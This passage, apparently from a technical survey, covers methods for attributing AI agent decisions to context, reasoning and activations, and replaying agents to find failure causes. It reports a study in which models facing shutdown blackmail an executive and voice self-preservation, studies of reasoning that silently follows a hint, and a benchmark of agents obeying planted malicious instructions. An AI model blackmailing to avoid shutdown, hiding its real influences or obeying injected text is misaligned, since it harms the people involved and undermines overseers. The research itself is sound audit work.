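Most contexts have no planted cause, so researchers often test attribution scores with further deletions. The top-k log-probability drop is the fall in the response's log-probability after deleting the k highest-scoring pieces. A larger drop means the method gave its highest scores to pieces that mattered more.

The linear datamodeling score measures how well attribution scores predict the effects of random deletions. For each deletion, the researcher adds up the attribution scores of the remaining pieces and computes the probability of the response with only those pieces in the context. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the sums and the probabilities, so a score of 1 means both rank the deletions in the same order.

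Both tests can give high scores to methods that share their weaknesses. Leave-one-out always achieves the largest possible drop when k is 1, because it ranks pieces by that drop. Suppose version 1 of the refund agent also has an instruction to be polite, and deleting it lowers the probability of a refund from 0.90 to 0.75. Its deletion score is 0.26 bits, so leave-one-out ranks it above the memory and the email, and this ranking gets the best possible score on the test. Deleting two pieces at a time would reveal the mistake, because removing the memory and the email together lowers the log-probability by 4.17 bits.

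The linear datamodeling score does not detect a different error, because it does not depend on the size of a method's scores. In the original version 1, with only the memory and the email, the deletion scores of 0.17 and the Shapley values of 2.08 both get a perfect 1 because they put the four combinations in the right order. An auditor could therefore choose deletion for its perfect result and wrongly conclude from its low scores that neither item mattered.

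### Text the model already knew

Neither test can detect when deleting a document fails to remove its information because the model already learned it in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, give the example of a document stating correctly that a function works in version 1 of pandas, a programming library. If the model learned this in training, it gives the same answer without the document, so the document gets a low score, just as an irrelevant one would.

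To study this, they controlled what the models knew. They trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B further on cybersecurity texts and kept a copy of each model from before this training. The training added knowledge. Without any context, accuracy on cybersecurity questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3 8B.

Their dataset, WMDP-Cyber++, contains 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Each comes with six relevant passages, three from the training texts and three from texts the researchers had left out of training. GPT-4o selected the passages and joined them into one document, with markers showing where each passage came from. The researchers tested ContextCite, TokenShapley, AttriBoT and TracLLM with four new metrics.

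The base-model context attribution score measures whether the highest-ranked passages matter to the original model, which has not had the extra training. It combines two fractions:

utility = (accuracy with only the top passages − accuracy with no context) / (accuracy with all passages − accuracy with no context)

removal impact = (accuracy with all passages − accuracy without the top passages) / (accuracy with all passages − accuracy with no context)

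Utility measures whether the top passages are sufficient, and removal impact measures whether they are necessary. The combined score is the square root of their product. In an all-or-nothing version of the refund agent, if either item were enough on its own, a single item would have a utility of 1 and a removal impact of 0. If both items were needed, a single item would have a utility of 0 and a removal impact of 1. The combined score would be 0 in both cases, so an auditor should look at the two fractions separately.

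Cross-model context attribution consistency compares a method's rankings before and after the extra training, with most weight on the top-ranked passages. Identical rankings score 1. The attribution preservation score is the harmonic mean of the first two metrics. The table gives the range across the three models, using the top three passages for the base-model score.

| Method | Base-model score | Consistency | Preservation score |
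|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.38–0.56 | 0.39–0.56 | 0.43–0.48 |
| TokenShapley | 0.13–0.53 | 0.42–0.46 | 0.20–0.47 |
| AttriBoT | 0.42–0.43 | 0.34–0.47 | 0.38–0.45 |
| TracLLM | 0.53–0.66 | 0.34–0.37 | 0.43–0.47 |

The consistency figures are very low. Two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33, so TracLLM's rankings before and after the training were hardly more alike than random ones. Extra training can change a model in other ways, so the new knowledge may not explain the whole difference. But scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM shifted downwards after the training, as expected if the models relied less on the passages. TokenShapley's scores, which come from internal representations, changed only slightly.

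These results also support the criticism of the usual tests. ContextCite had the highest linear datamodeling score on nearly every dataset, including 0.97 for Llama on one of them, but other methods often ranked first on the preservation score. Trinh and colleagues point out that ContextCite is fitted to random deletions and that AttriBoT measures single deletions. They recommend using their metrics alongside the usual tests.

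The fourth metric, source separation precision, is the share of passages whose source a method identifies correctly. Attribution methods normally produce only scores, so the researchers added rules to convert the scores into sources. For AttriBoT and TokenShapley, a passage with at least one-sixth of the total positive score counted as new information from the context, and any other passage counted as knowledge from training. For ContextCite and TracLLM, the rule also used the model's ability to produce the response without any context. Guessing would give a precision of 0.5, and the best result was 0.52, from TokenShapley on Llama.

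This test was almost impossible for a deletion method to pass. It used only questions that the model got wrong before the extra training but answered correctly without context afterward. The model therefore needed neither kind of passage, and deleting either might have had little effect. The labels also record where a passage came from, which may differ from what the model used. The result is good evidence that these scores cannot reveal a passage's source, but weaker evidence about how often the problem misleads people in ordinary use.

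A low deletion score is still correct if the auditor is asking whether the decision would have changed without the document. It is misleading if the auditor concludes that the document was irrelevant or that the model did not read it. In the TracLLM paper, Wang and colleagues suggest also running the model with no context. If the decision remains likely, the model's training can account for it. In the refund example, the probability of a refund without context is 0.05, so training alone cannot explain the refund in either version.

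An auditor can change the document and check whether the decision changes to match. This tests whether the model relied on the document or on its training when both were available, which the no-context run does not show. If a refund policy allows 30 days, the auditor can change the figure to 14 and ask about a parcel from 20 days ago. A refusal would show that the model uses the policy document when it conflicts with its training, even if deleting the original policy has no effect.

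### Unnatural prompts

Deleting text can change more than the auditor intended. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "He" refer to John. In an agent's context, deleting a tool result but keeping the tool call leaves a request with no answer, which the agent may never see in normal use. The agent might repeat the call or report an error, making the payment under audit less likely for reasons unrelated to the result's content. The problem is probably worse for methods that delete half the context at once. Shortening the prompt can also change probabilities by itself, and Wang and colleagues suspect in the AttnTrace paper that this makes deletion scores noisy.

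One remedy is to replace the deleted text with a placeholder, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention but do not adopt. A placeholder keeps the structure of the conversation, but a model may react to being told that something is missing.

For an audit, it is better to replace the piece with a plausible alternative. The auditor could replace the email demanding a refund with each of several ordinary customer emails and average the results. The prompt then looks normal, and the auditor learns something more useful, namely what the agent would have done if the customer had written something else.

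The email's score depends on which alternatives it is compared with. Suppose that, in version 1 with the memory present, polite questions about delivery give a refund probability of 0.80 and complaints without a demand give 0.88. The email's score is then 0.17 bits against the questions but only 0.03 bits against the complaints. Both scores are correct. They differ because most of the email's small effect came from its being a complaint.

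The auditor should also avoid replacements that the rest of the context makes likely. If customers with the memory on file usually demand refunds, a program that fills the gap with a typical email will usually insert another demand. The score will then be close to zero even when the refund depended on the demand, because the context still contains one.

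## Changing the model's written reasoning and internal activations

Deleting or replacing context shows which inputs a decision depended on, but not what the model did with them. An agent may write pages of reasoning between reading an email and issuing a refund, and it computes a huge number of activations for every token. An auditor who can run the model can change the reasoning or the activations partway through and see whether the decision changes.

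### Regenerating the reasoning from one sentence

A sentence can predict a decision without having influenced it. If an agent writes "so the customer gets a refund", a refund nearly always follows, but the agent may have settled on it several paragraphs earlier. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure how much a sentence mattered by resampling:

1. Keep the reasoning up to and including the sentence, let the model finish 100 times, and record the final answers.
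2. Cut the reasoning just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times, so that it writes something new in that place.
3. Discard the runs in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one.
4. Compute the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of answers.

Suppose the refund agent grants a refund in 90% of the runs that keep the sentence and in 50% of the runs that replace it with a different one. The divergence is 0.5 log<sub>2</sub>(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log<sub>2</sub>(0.5/0.1), or 0.74 bits. If the rate were 90% in both cases, the divergence would be zero, however firmly the agent announced a refund in that sentence. For a yes-or-no decision, an auditor should also report the difference of 40 percentage points, because it shows the direction of the effect. With 100 runs on each side, a difference below about 10 points could easily be due to chance.

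Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each of ten hard maths problems. With forced answers, sentences that carried out calculations seemed to matter most. With resampling, the most important sentences were those where the model made a plan, or expressed uncertainty and backtracked. Once the model has a plan, it will usually do the calculation whatever the exact wording, so a calculation sentence changes the forced answer but not the final one.

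In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied the number of digits, five, by four and got 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. In its thirteenth sentence, it started converting the number to decimal instead, and the share of runs ending in the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing the model to answer at that point does not reveal this rise because the model has not yet done the conversion.

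Resampling every sentence takes a lot of compute but is practical for a single disputed decision. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so testing every sentence at 100 continuations each takes about 14,400 continuations. If each continuation is half the length of a solution on average, that is roughly 30 million tokens. Like deleting one piece of context, resampling one sentence can miss its influence when the same information appears elsewhere. Bogdan and colleagues list this redundancy among the problems they have not solved.

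### Hand-written edits and steps that reappear

Writing a replacement sentence by hand would require far fewer resources, but Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) show in *Thought Branches* why this can mislead an auditor. In one of their scenarios, a model reads company emails revealing that an executive will shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. The researchers inserted sentences into the reasoning that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to stop. They wrote some of these sentences themselves and copied others from a different model or from another run of the same model. They also had the model generate many possible next sentences at the chosen point and picked those with the intended meaning.

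Inserting hand-written or copied sentences barely changed the blackmail rate. Sentences that the model had generated for that exact point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. Of the hand-written sentences, 24.5% had no visible effect on the text just after the insertion, compared with 11.4% of the generated ones. Macar and colleagues found that the model often ignored or quickly overrode sentences that did not fit. The generated sentences may also have contained more than the intended meaning, such as a specific alternative plan, which could explain part of their larger effect. An auditor who edits the reasoning by hand and sees no change therefore can't conclude that the reasoning was irrelevant.

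The model may also repeat a deleted idea a few lines later. Macar and colleagues therefore remove the idea each time it returns and count the removals needed as a measure of its resilience. They recompute the sentence's importance using only runs in which the idea never comes back. Statements about self-preservation, such as a claim that the model's survival comes first, disappeared after about one to four removals. Their divergence was only 0.001 to 0.003, so the stated motive had almost no measurable effect on whether the model blackmailed anyone. Macar and colleagues present this as a null finding because a motive could affect the model's activations without appearing in the text.

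Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects, but this result is less convincing because nearly every run that ends in blackmail contains a plan for it. Keeping only the runs without a plan therefore partly selects runs that ended some other way, which exaggerates the plan's effect.

### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

Reasoning can also omit something that affected the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the model give that answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they took a piece of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then added its first sentence to a prompt without the hint, then its first two sentences, and so on, running the model 100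 times at each stage.

The more of the reasoning Macar and colleagues moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, and no single sentence contained the bias. The model also wrote "Wait", which often begins a correction, 30% less often when it had seen a hint. They call this "nudged reasoning", in which the hint slightly changes many small choices about which facts to recall and when to reconsider.

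The gradual increase is weaker evidence than it looks, because any reasoning that ends in (B) would make (B) more likely when moved to a new prompt. Moving reasoning that reached (B) without a hint would give a fairer comparison. But the experiment shows that a hint can still influence the answer through reasoning the model wrote while it had the hint, as in the earlier example of the refund agent's memory.

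Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, such as a model's written reasoning. Macar and colleagues used it to study a model that decided whether to interview job applicants. They kept each résumé the same but varied the name to suggest a Black woman or a White man. Across eight résumés, differences in which kinds of sentences appeared in the reasoning accounted for an average of 77.5% of the name's effect, although the result was statistically significant for only five résumés. They controlled the names but not the sentences, and estimated the sentences' share by regression. The 77.5% could therefore partly reflect sentences that merely accompanied a decision the model was already likely to make.

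### Activation patching with one pair of prompts

Some influences never appear in the text, so an auditor may need to intervene on the activations themselves. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, use two prompts that suit a demonstration of activation patching. One is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Austin". The other has Oakland in place of Dallas, and the model answers "Sacramento". The procedure is:

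1. Run the Oakland prompt and save the activations at every layer and token position.
2. Run the Dallas prompt and record how strongly the model favours Austin over Sacramento.
3. Run the Dallas prompt again, but overwrite the activations at one layer and position with those saved from Oakland. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Measure how far the preference moved towards Sacramento.
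5. Repeat for other layers and positions.

Suppose the log-odds of Austin over Sacramento are +4 on the Dallas prompt and −4 on the Oakland prompt. If a patch on the Dallas prompt lowers them to −2, it produces 6/8, or 75%, of the full change. The activations at the patched location must contain much of what distinguishes Dallas from Oakland for this question.

Lindsey and colleagues made a more precise change in the real model, suppressing groups of internal units associated with Texas and activating those associated with California. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model works out the state and uses it to find the capital. They also found a direct route from Dallas to Austin that operates alongside the two-step one.

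The direction of the patch matters when context items are redundant. In version 1 of the refund agent, either the email or the memory is enough to make a refund likely. Suppose one set of activations carries all of the email's influence. Copying those activations into a run with neither item raises the probability of a refund from 0.05 to 0.80, but removing them from a run with both items lowers it only from 0.90 to 0.80. An auditor should try both directions and report both results.

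Patching also allows a stricter form of causal mediation, because the researcher sets the intermediate step instead of estimating its effect by regression. In an invented example, an email raises the probability of a refund from 0.05 to 0.80, a total effect of 0.75. Patching one attention head's activation from the run with the email into the run without it raises the probability to 0.50, so the indirect effect through that head is 0.45. Keeping the email but giving the head its activation from the run without the email results in a probability of 0.20, so the direct effect is 0.15. These two effects total 0.60, and the remaining 0.15 occurs only when the head and the other routes act together. An auditor who reports the percentage of an effect that passes "through" a component should explain how they treated this remainder.

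*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, treats one successful patch as evidence that an activation is relevant on the prompts tested. It sets a higher standard for identifying the responsible circuit, the set of components that together produce a behaviour. Patching should restore the behaviour, removing the circuit should destroy it, a simpler replacement should preserve it, and the results should hold on new examples.

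### Attribution graphs

Patching every activation one at a time produces a long list of effects but does not show how they are connected. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a method developed at Anthropic that draws a graph of the steps leading to one output token. Researchers train artificial units called "features" to reproduce the outputs of the parts of the model that process each position separately, then replace those parts with the features. Features are rarely active and often respond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas.

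For a given prompt, the method keeps the original model's attention patterns fixed and adds "error nodes" that supply whatever the features don't reproduce, so the features and error nodes together match the original output exactly. An arrow between two features shows how much the earlier one contributed to the later one's input. In the graph for the Dallas prompt, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin".

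Two scores estimate how much of the computation such a graph captures. The replacement score is the share of the prompt's influence on the output that passes only through features, not error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. In an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a later version of the method, reached 0.617 and 0.902 on 100 prompts. The models and prompts may differ, so these figures don't measure progress.

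That does not mean the graph explains 60% of the decision. To compute the scores, Ameisen and colleagues ignore whether each influence was for or against the output, rescale the influences on each node to add up to 1, and multiply them along paths, much as CAGE does with sentences. The scores also leave out why the model attended to one token and not another. A graph small enough to read explains even less. In one example, cutting a graph from 236 nodes to 55 lowered completeness from 0.87 to 0.70. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

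The features may also reach the right output in a different way from the original model. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by suppressing features in the original model. The graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change but got much worse over many layers. An auditor should treat a graph as hypotheses and test the important ones in the original model.

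Fixed attention is a serious limitation for audits. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced its answer, (B), to the letter B in the prompt but did not show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. A graph of the refund decision could trace the refund to the email without showing why the agent attended to the email rather than the shop's policy. In another case, the model refused a scrambled request for malicious software, and error nodes hid almost everything between the request and the refusal.

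Later work addresses the attention problem. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains attention patterns through pairs of interacting features and adds them to the graphs. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) announced circuit tracing with attention on Neuronpedia, a public website for studying models' internals. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* looks for the signals that make each attention head attend where it does, using a single run and no replacement features. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds graphs for selected sentences of a model's reasoning to find cases where the text and the internal computation do not match. Auditors can try the basic method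 themselves on models with public weights, because Anthropic released the software in 2025.

### When other components compensate

If a researcher removes an important component, later components often change in a way that partly restores the output. This effect, called self-repair, makes the removed component look less important than it was. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) uses a simple approximation:

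change in output ≈ −(direct effect of the component) + self-repair

If a head adds 5 units to the preference for the right answer, but removing it lowers the preference by only 3 units, self-repair is 2 units.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to compensate for damage are usually active beforehand, rather than switching on in response. Suppose an attention head adds 5 to the output and a later neuron always subtracts 40% of whatever the head adds. Together they contribute 5 − 2 = 3. Removing the head also eliminates the neuron's subtraction, so the output falls by 3 instead of 5, and the neuron seems to have added 2 in response.

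To tell these explanations apart, Ahmad and colleagues varied the strength of the signal instead of deleting it. Their four models judged whether statements were true or false, and one or two neurons in each carried more than half of the total effect. In 68 of the 81 later units they tested, the unit's contribution changed roughly in a straight line as the signal varied. It would have stayed flat and then jumped if the units switched on only after serious damage. Of those 68 units, 52 opposed the original signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the results at other strengths with R<sup>2</sup> between 0.65 and 0.91. The researchers had selected units that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may be different elsewhere.

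*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that there is more than one mechanism. In that study, removing ten heads one by one from a small model steadily weakened some opposing heads, as Ahmad and colleagues would expect. Other heads, called "backup" heads, contributed more after full removal, but not when the researchers cut only the direct input these heads received from the removed ones, so their response probably depends on indirect routes.

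Self-repair is less of a problem for an audit than for a study of what each component does. If an auditor asks whether the refund would have happened without a component, the fall of 3 is the right number to use, because the rest of the model would have responded as it did in the test. It would be wrong, though, to conclude that the component contributed only 3. True backups can hide each other's effects when removed one at a time, as in Wang's experiment on induction heads, so the auditor has to remove them together.

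### The value put in its place

To remove an activation, a researcher has to replace it with another value, because the network needs a number there. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the activation's average over many prompts, and resampling uses its value from another prompt. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, note that mean ablation is less likely than zero ablation to create a state that never occurs in normal use.

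Ahmad and colleagues put all three on one scale, where +1 is the activation's original value, −1 is its value on the opposite prompt, and 0 is halfway between. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for the matching false one. Setting it to zero corresponds to −2 on this scale, well beyond the −1 that the false statement produces. If the average over all prompts is 1.5, mean ablation corresponds to −0.5. Two researchers could therefore both say they "removed" the neuron after making changes of very different sizes. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports a case in which zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

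Even a value between two natural ones can produce an unnatural activation when the researcher changes only part of it. Suppose unit A is 0 for Texas and 1 for California, but nothing later in the model reads it. Unit B is always 0, but would push the model towards "Sacramento" if it were higher. The activations are therefore (0, 0) for Texas and (1, 0) for California. If a researcher patches California's value into the Texas activation along only the diagonal direction, in which A and B rise together, the result is (0.5, 0.5). B is now active and the answer moves towards Sacramento, so the diagonal direction seems to represent which US state the model is considering, even though neither unit affects the answer in normal use.

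Researchers disagree about how much this matters. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that patches can succeed through dormant routes of this kind, while Wu and colleagues disputed how common the problem is in practice. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that unnatural activations are common across several methods, but also analysed when they are harmless. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* adds test cases with known misleading patches, which others can use to check detection methods.

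As when replacing text, an auditor can avoid the worst of these problems by using a realistic alternative. Here, that means whole activations from a run in which the customer sent an ordinary question. Patching one component can still combine activations from the two runs in a way the model would never produce by itself, so the auditor should check that several alternatives give similar results.

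### Different circuits for the same behaviour

More than one circuit may pass the tests for explaining a behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough to check every candidate circuit, and found many that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, each with several valid interpretations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found signs of the same problem in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, alternative circuits were more common when a model was unsure of its answer than when it was confident. Auditors are likely to see many borderline decisions, so they may often face this problem.

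Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much the explanations of two analysts using the same tool could differ. Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task described earlier, using 15,840 combinations of settings from published software. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might give a regulator. Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common placed it in late layers. The typical pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

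Part of the disagreement arose because the circuits differed in size. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only by which layers they were in, the statements differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. A third of the 7,561 circuits contained ten of the model's 32,491 connections, which is probably too few to explain much. The study also covers only one small model and one task.

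*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* offers a partial defence, since circuits that look different may carry out the same computation. Mahale tested this and found almost no agreement between the circuits in function either. It is safer to claim less, as Joshi and colleagues do when they distinguish an intervention that affects refusal from *the* refusal mechanism. An intervention can affect refusal even if overwriting different activations would have had the same effect.

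### A web agent that invents page elements

Most of this research uses short prompts and one-word answers. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) tried to explain a failure that occurs in real use. Their agent, which runs on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, browses live websites and must choose each action from a list. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it chose something not on the list, often a search box the page did not have.

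The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, to predict this failure from the last token of the prompt, before the agent wrote anything. It gave a random invented action a higher risk score than a random valid one 80% of the time. They then steered the agent by shifting its activations along the direction that a similar probe had learned. This corrected up to 85% of the invented actions but broke 7% of the valid ones. At those rates, steering would correct about 277 of every 1,000 actions and break about 47. An action counted as corrected if it was on the list, even if it did not help with the task.

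Steering shows that the direction affects the outcome, but it doesn't show how the agent arrived at the mistake. The direction also depended on formatting, since both the probe and the steering became much less effective when the researchers changed the text format of the action list.

Attempts to find the responsible components mostly failed. The best combination of changes to attention heads and other layers corrected only 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Strengthening single layers could make the agent produce invalid actions, but these were often gibberish, unlike its usual plausible inventions. This is another case of the off-distribution problem, because the intervention caused a different failure from the one under investigation.

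Patching suggested that the list of actions was an important input. The researchers took cases where the agent had invented a "Search" element and added random noise to different parts of the prompt. The probability of "Search" was 0.33 with noise in the list, compared with about 0.68 with noise in the other parts they tried. Restoring the original activations raised the probability by up to 0.36, but that increase came at the last of the model's 28 layers, so it hardly narrows down where the mistake began. The researchers also could not tell which property of the list was responsible. In about half of the valid steps, corrupting the list had little effect because the agent had used the same element earlier and could recover it from its own history.

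They also lacked matched prompts like the Dallas and Oakland pair, because valid and invented actions came from different pages, tasks and histories. They tried to create pairs by deleting the agent's chosen action from the list and running the agent again, but it invented an action in only 38% of these cases. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs only 28% of the time, and the two runs were often on different pages, so their activations were no longer comparable.

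## Replaying an agent from an earlier state

To replay an agent, an auditor restores it to an earlier state and runs it forward again, with or without a change. Once two runs diverge, the auditor can no longer match their activations, but can still compare how the runs end. Replay requires a working copy of the agent and its tools, so many researchers use an easier method, in which a person or a language model reads the finished record and names the step that caused the failure.

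### Judges that read the finished record

The Who&When benchmark, released in 2025, tests how well language models identify the step that caused a run to fail. It contains 184 failed runs of systems in which several models work together. In each run, human annotators marked the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed. Shah reports that the best accuracy at identifying that step was about 14% in the original tests.

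Scores have risen since then. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested newer models on part of the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra identified the marked step in 52% of the short runs (nine steps on average), and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 did so in 39% of the longer ones (29 steps on average). These percentages correspond to 33 of 63 runs and 11 of 28, which are too few for precise estimates. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, reached 52.7% on all 184 runs. They had a model first map which steps used information from earlier ones, then trace how errors spread. The same model scored 17.9% when it read the whole record at once.

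Zheng and colleagues also trained linear probes on the activations of small models. On the short runs, a probe on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model found the step that annotators had marked 48% of the time, compared with 14% for the best of three prompting methods. The model's activations therefore contained information that its answers did not reflect. But the probe was trained on the human labels, so this result shows only that activations can predict which step annotators will mark.

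Those labels are also judgements made from the record. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) follows the same practice and does not ask annotators to carry out the correction they have in mind. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rechecked 29 Who&When runs and considered the label uncertain in 14 of them. In seven, they found no clear error at the marked step. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* argues that many failures have several plausible explanations, so a benchmark that accepts only one answer can count a reasonable judgement as wrong.

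The two versions of the refund agent could leave identical logs. Even a more accurate judge who knows only the log would then have to give the same explanation for both. But removing the email would probably have prevented the refund only in version 2, where the refund needs both items.

Comparing thousands of recorded runs does not necessarily show which context caused a decision. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs that tests whether agents obey malicious instructions. They asked whether agents were more likely to act on instructions in responses from online services or in local files, memories and tool descriptions. The instruction was in a service response in 84.9% of the unsafe runs they could classify, about the same as the 84.6% of classified tasks in which the benchmark's designers had put it there. After adjusting for the type of attack and behaviour,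 the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service responses, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data do not show that either source was more dangerous.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also counted only the runs in which they could locate the agent's first contact with the instruction. In those runs, the rate of unsafe actions was 58% for service responses and 66% for the local sources, reversing the earlier order. This comparison is also unreliable, because they could locate the first contact in 97% of the service cases but only 69% of the local ones.

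*Who&When Pro*, released in July 2026, has labels with a better causal basis. Its makers replayed the start of a successful run exactly, introduced an error at a chosen step, and let the agent continue. They built 12,326 failed runs this way and, according to *ReCast* (2026), kept only errors that turned success into failure. On 300 of the text runs, Deng and colleagues' method reached 80.3%.

A high score on these runs does not show that a judge identified the cause of the failure. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word classifier that received each step without the task or the rest of the run. It found the planted error in all 311 runs of one agent and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another. GPT-4.1, given the whole record, found 59% of the errors in the first set. In that set, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped right after the planted error.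 Judges that Xu and Gao trained on the labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when the researchers added reasoning to the later steps.

On another benchmark, a similar word classifier beat GPT-4.1 on planted errors, 66% to 48%, but lost on natural failures, where agents had made the errors themselves, 20% to 55%. An auditor choosing a judge should therefore look at its results on natural failures.

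A judge can still suggest which steps to test, and its suggestions are more useful when it has a fuller record. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* reports that adding everything the agents read to the record of what they wrote raised attribution accuracy by up to 76.5%.

### Redrawing one step at a time

Shah's Causal Agent Replay, from June 2026, tests steps by running the agent again. The auditor can make five kinds of change: have the model choose its action again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to a different model from that step onwards. The basic test uses only the first kind:

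1. Choose a score for the outcome, such as 1 for an improper refund and 0 otherwise.
2. Keep all recorded actions before the chosen step, and let the same model choose again at that step from the same context.
3. Let the agent continue to the end, and repeat this many times.
4. Calculate the share of bad outcomes and its difference from the original run, with a confidence interval for each.
5. Do the same for every other step.

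Replaying an agent from an earlier state is like resampling a sentence of the model's reasoning, except that later actions and tool results can also change. More runs give a more precise estimate of how often the agent makes a given decision. If 18 of 20 runs end in a refund, the 95% interval for the refund rate is about 0.70 to 0.97, compared with about 0.85 to 0.93 for 180 of 200.

Redrawing an early step also redraws every random choice after it. Suppose an agent looks up an order, decides whether to give a refund, and issues the refund if it decided to. It decides to give a refund 60% of the time, whatever the lookup returns. In the original run, it gave a refund. If the auditor redraws the lookup, the agent also decides again, so the refund rate falls from 100% to 60%. Redrawing the decision lowers the rate by the same amount, so the lookup appears to matter as much as the decision.

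Shah's solution, the point-of-commitment rule, selects the latest step where the confidence interval for the change excludes zero, which in this example is the decision. Redrawing the final step changes nothing, because the agent has already committed to the refund. With too few runs, the rule may miss a small effect at a late step and select an earlier step instead.

The basic test also measures only how much the outcome depends on the model's random choices. Suppose the customer's first message contains a planted instruction that the agent always obeys. Redrawing any step then produces another refund, so the rule finds no point of commitment, even though the message caused every refund. To detect this, the auditor has to edit the message, not just redraw actions.

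If a failure depends on two steps together, testing them separately can count the same effect twice. Shah divides the effect between the steps using Shapley values, estimated from random orderings of the steps, just as they are for pieces of context. The value of a set of steps is how often the outcome is bad when the method keeps the recorded actions at those steps and resamples the actions at the others.

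Shah checked both methods on small artificial systems with known causes. In a three-step system where only the middle step mattered, the point-of-commitment rule found that step. In another system, the outcome was bad only if the first two steps both went wrong. The estimated Shapley values were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0, with a sum of 0.909. The correct total was 0.91, which means that each of the two steps went wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. The exact Shapley value for each was therefore

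½ [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455

Redrawing the first step and everything after it lowers the bad-outcome rate by 0.91, and redrawing from the second step onward lowers it by 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, well above the true total.

The estimates are accurate, but they show only that the calculations work on simple systems. Shah did not test whether the method finds a planted cause in a real language-model agent. A Shapley value also does not show whether two steps were redundant or worked only together, the same weakness described earlier for pieces of context.

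### Replacing a step with a better one

CausalFlow and DoVer replace a suspected mistake and check whether the run then succeeds. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) have a language model write three corrected versions of each step in a failed run. A step gets a Causal Responsibility Score of 1 if any of the three versions leads to success, and 0 otherwise. Across four sets of problems, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%.

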